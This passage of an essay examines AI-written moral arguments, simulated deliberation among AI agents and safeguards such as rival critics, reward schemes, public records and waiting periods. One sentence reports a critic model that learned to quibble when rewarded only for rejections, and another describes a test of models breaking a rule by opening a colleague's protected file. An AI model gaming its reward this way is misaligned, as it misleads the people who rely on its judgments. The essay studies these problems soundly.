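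This would also help in judging replies that narrow a claim, which seem like defeats in a debate. Henselmans and colleagues note that a concession can be a legitimate step towards agreement when someone else has standing to accept or reject the justification. Patients could say whether a lottery with free tests met their complaint or avoided it.

Actual discourse is slow, and some of the people affected, such as the future inhabitants of a settlement on Mars, can't take part. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems approximate the agreement people would reach, and spend more effort on this when the stakes are high. In one version, each AI debater represents a different group, and a human committee accepts or rejects the bargain the debaters reach.

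They suggest measuring a bargain by multiplying the gains of everyone it affects,

Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δu_N,

where Δu is how much better off a person is than with no agreement. Suppose one kidney policy gives listed patients and the hospital 4 units each, and another gives them 3 each. The products are 16 and 9, so the first policy wins. Now add the patients who can't afford the tests, who would gain 0.5 from the first policy and 3 from the second. The products become 8 and 27, and the second policy wins. The arithmetic is useful only if somebody has remembered to include everyone.

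Levine and colleagues tested part of the idea by asking models whether to break a rule for everyone's benefit, for instance by opening a protected file that belongs to a colleague nobody can reach. Models that simulated a negotiation gave nearly perfect answers. But the researchers had written the correct answers using their own theory of what people would agree to, so the test shows that models can follow the method, but not that simulated people want what real people want.

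Other evidence suggests that AI agents often do not bring as wide a range of opinions to a debate as people do. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports 1,320 discussions among groups of five AI agents on 12 topics that citizens' assemblies had debated. The agents were about as respectful as people and gave reasons about as well, but their opinions at the start were only about a third as varied, with a spread of 6.5 compared with 18.8 for people. Mixing models from rival companies raised the spread to about 9.5.

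Flechtner also scored how closely participants' agreement about the relevant considerations matched their agreement about policy. Discussion raised this score by about 0.10 in the human assemblies and by 0.03 among AI agents given detailed instructions on how to deliberate. The agents' score fell on some ethically contested topics, such as begging policy in Uppsala, Sweden.

In a small follow-up, the agents received value profiles based on real people's survey answers. Their opinions then varied more than people's, but discussion still did not improve the score. The agents moved closer together on the considerations without changing their policy preferences, whereas people in the assemblies had mainly moved closer together on policy preferences.

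Newer models have not solved the problem. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) used six models, including two versions of GPT-6, to play Korean citizens. In the main test, 640 simulated citizens answered eight policy questions, and the results for each demographic group differed from real surveys by an average of 29 percentage points. In 110 comparisons where one real group favoured a position more than another group did, the simulation got the direction right 49 times and wrong 51 times.

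Many of the agents changed their minds during discussion, but not necessarily because of good arguments. In five of the six models, the groups' final positions were nearly the same when the researchers hid everyone else's messages. Jang and colleagues conclude that such simulations may be useful for raising arguments but should not replace a real public. A hospital could use simulated patients to prepare for a consultation, but not to establish that an objection has been answered.

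AI can also help real people talk to one another. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* describes the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements of common ground for people who disagree. Participants endorsed its statements more than those of human mediators, and it wrote them in seconds. A critic in Communications of the ACM objected that finding consensus without human interaction is not deliberation. The method could also leave an objection unsettled, because the statement that is easiest for everyone to endorse may omit it.

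### An arrangement worth trying

The most defensible arrangement would combine five safeguards. Institutions have used versions of each elsewhere, but the full combination is only a proposal for AI-written moral arguments.

The critics should come from companies that compete with the one that owns the AI author. Researchers have combined rival companies' models in experiments, which modestly increased variety. The stronger reason for using rivals is that they have less to gain from protecting the author. The experiments did not test this, because none of the companies stood to benefit from exposing a competitor's bad argument.

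Critics, or their owners, should earn a reward when a decider upholds an objection. Software companies already pay outsiders who find security flaws. There should also be a penalty for failed objections, because Google DeepMind's critic learned to quibble when it gained only from rejections. If an upheld objection earns R, a rejected one costs c, and the critic expects to succeed with probability p, raising the objection pays when

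pR − (1 − p)c > 0, or p > c / (R + c).

If the reward R for a successful objection is 3 and the penalty c for a failed one is 1, a critic should raise any objection with more than a 25% chance of success. A much higher penalty would discourage critics from raising the unusual objections that models already tend to miss. Any such reward also gives critics a reason to please the panel that judges them, so the organisers should change its members often and tell critics nothing about them.

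A public record would list every serious objection, the reply, the ruling, the votes and the owner of each model. Some journals and conferences already publish referees' reports with the authors' responses. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes a related system that would trace the sources of an AI's account of a discussion and let people contest how it represents them. Over time, the public record would also give each critic the track record that lay people need.

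Human outsiders should be able to reopen a question. Courts can reopen cases when new evidence comes to light, and Britain has an independent commission that can send old convictions back to the appeal courts. A moral question could be reopened when someone raises a new objection or when an affected group was never consulted. Patients who never reached the waiting list could then require the hospital to answer them, even if a panel had approved the lottery years earlier.

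Finally, people should wait before doing anything irreversible. Sweden changes its constitution only after two parliamentary votes with an election in between. A similar pause would give outsiders time to object and let a panel vote again after the most persuasive replies had faded from memory.

### What it would cost

These safeguards would remove much of the speed that made AI attractive. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 serious moral arguments a day and critics raise ten objections to each. At ten minutes per objection, which is within the usual range for LMCA's expert raters, reading them all once would take about 1,670 hours, or a day's work for more than 200 experts, not counting time spent consulting patients. If only one argument in a hundred went through the full process, two experts could do the reading.

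Someone would have to choose which arguments to examine, and could protect a bad one by calling it unimportant. Also examining a random sample of the arguments they passed over would make this harder. The right to reopen questions would need limits, because a company could use AI to flood a panel with petitions against a policy it disliked. But strict limits would mostly hurt the people the right is meant to help, those without lawyers or money.

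Delay can also do harm, because if the hospital's present system is unfair, patients will die under it while the panel waits for its second vote. A one-year trial of the lottery would let the hospital act sooner and change course later, but the change would come too late for a patient who died after losing the draw. In the debate about settling space, deciding to wait also means taking a side, because one of the disputed premises is that delay is a loss.
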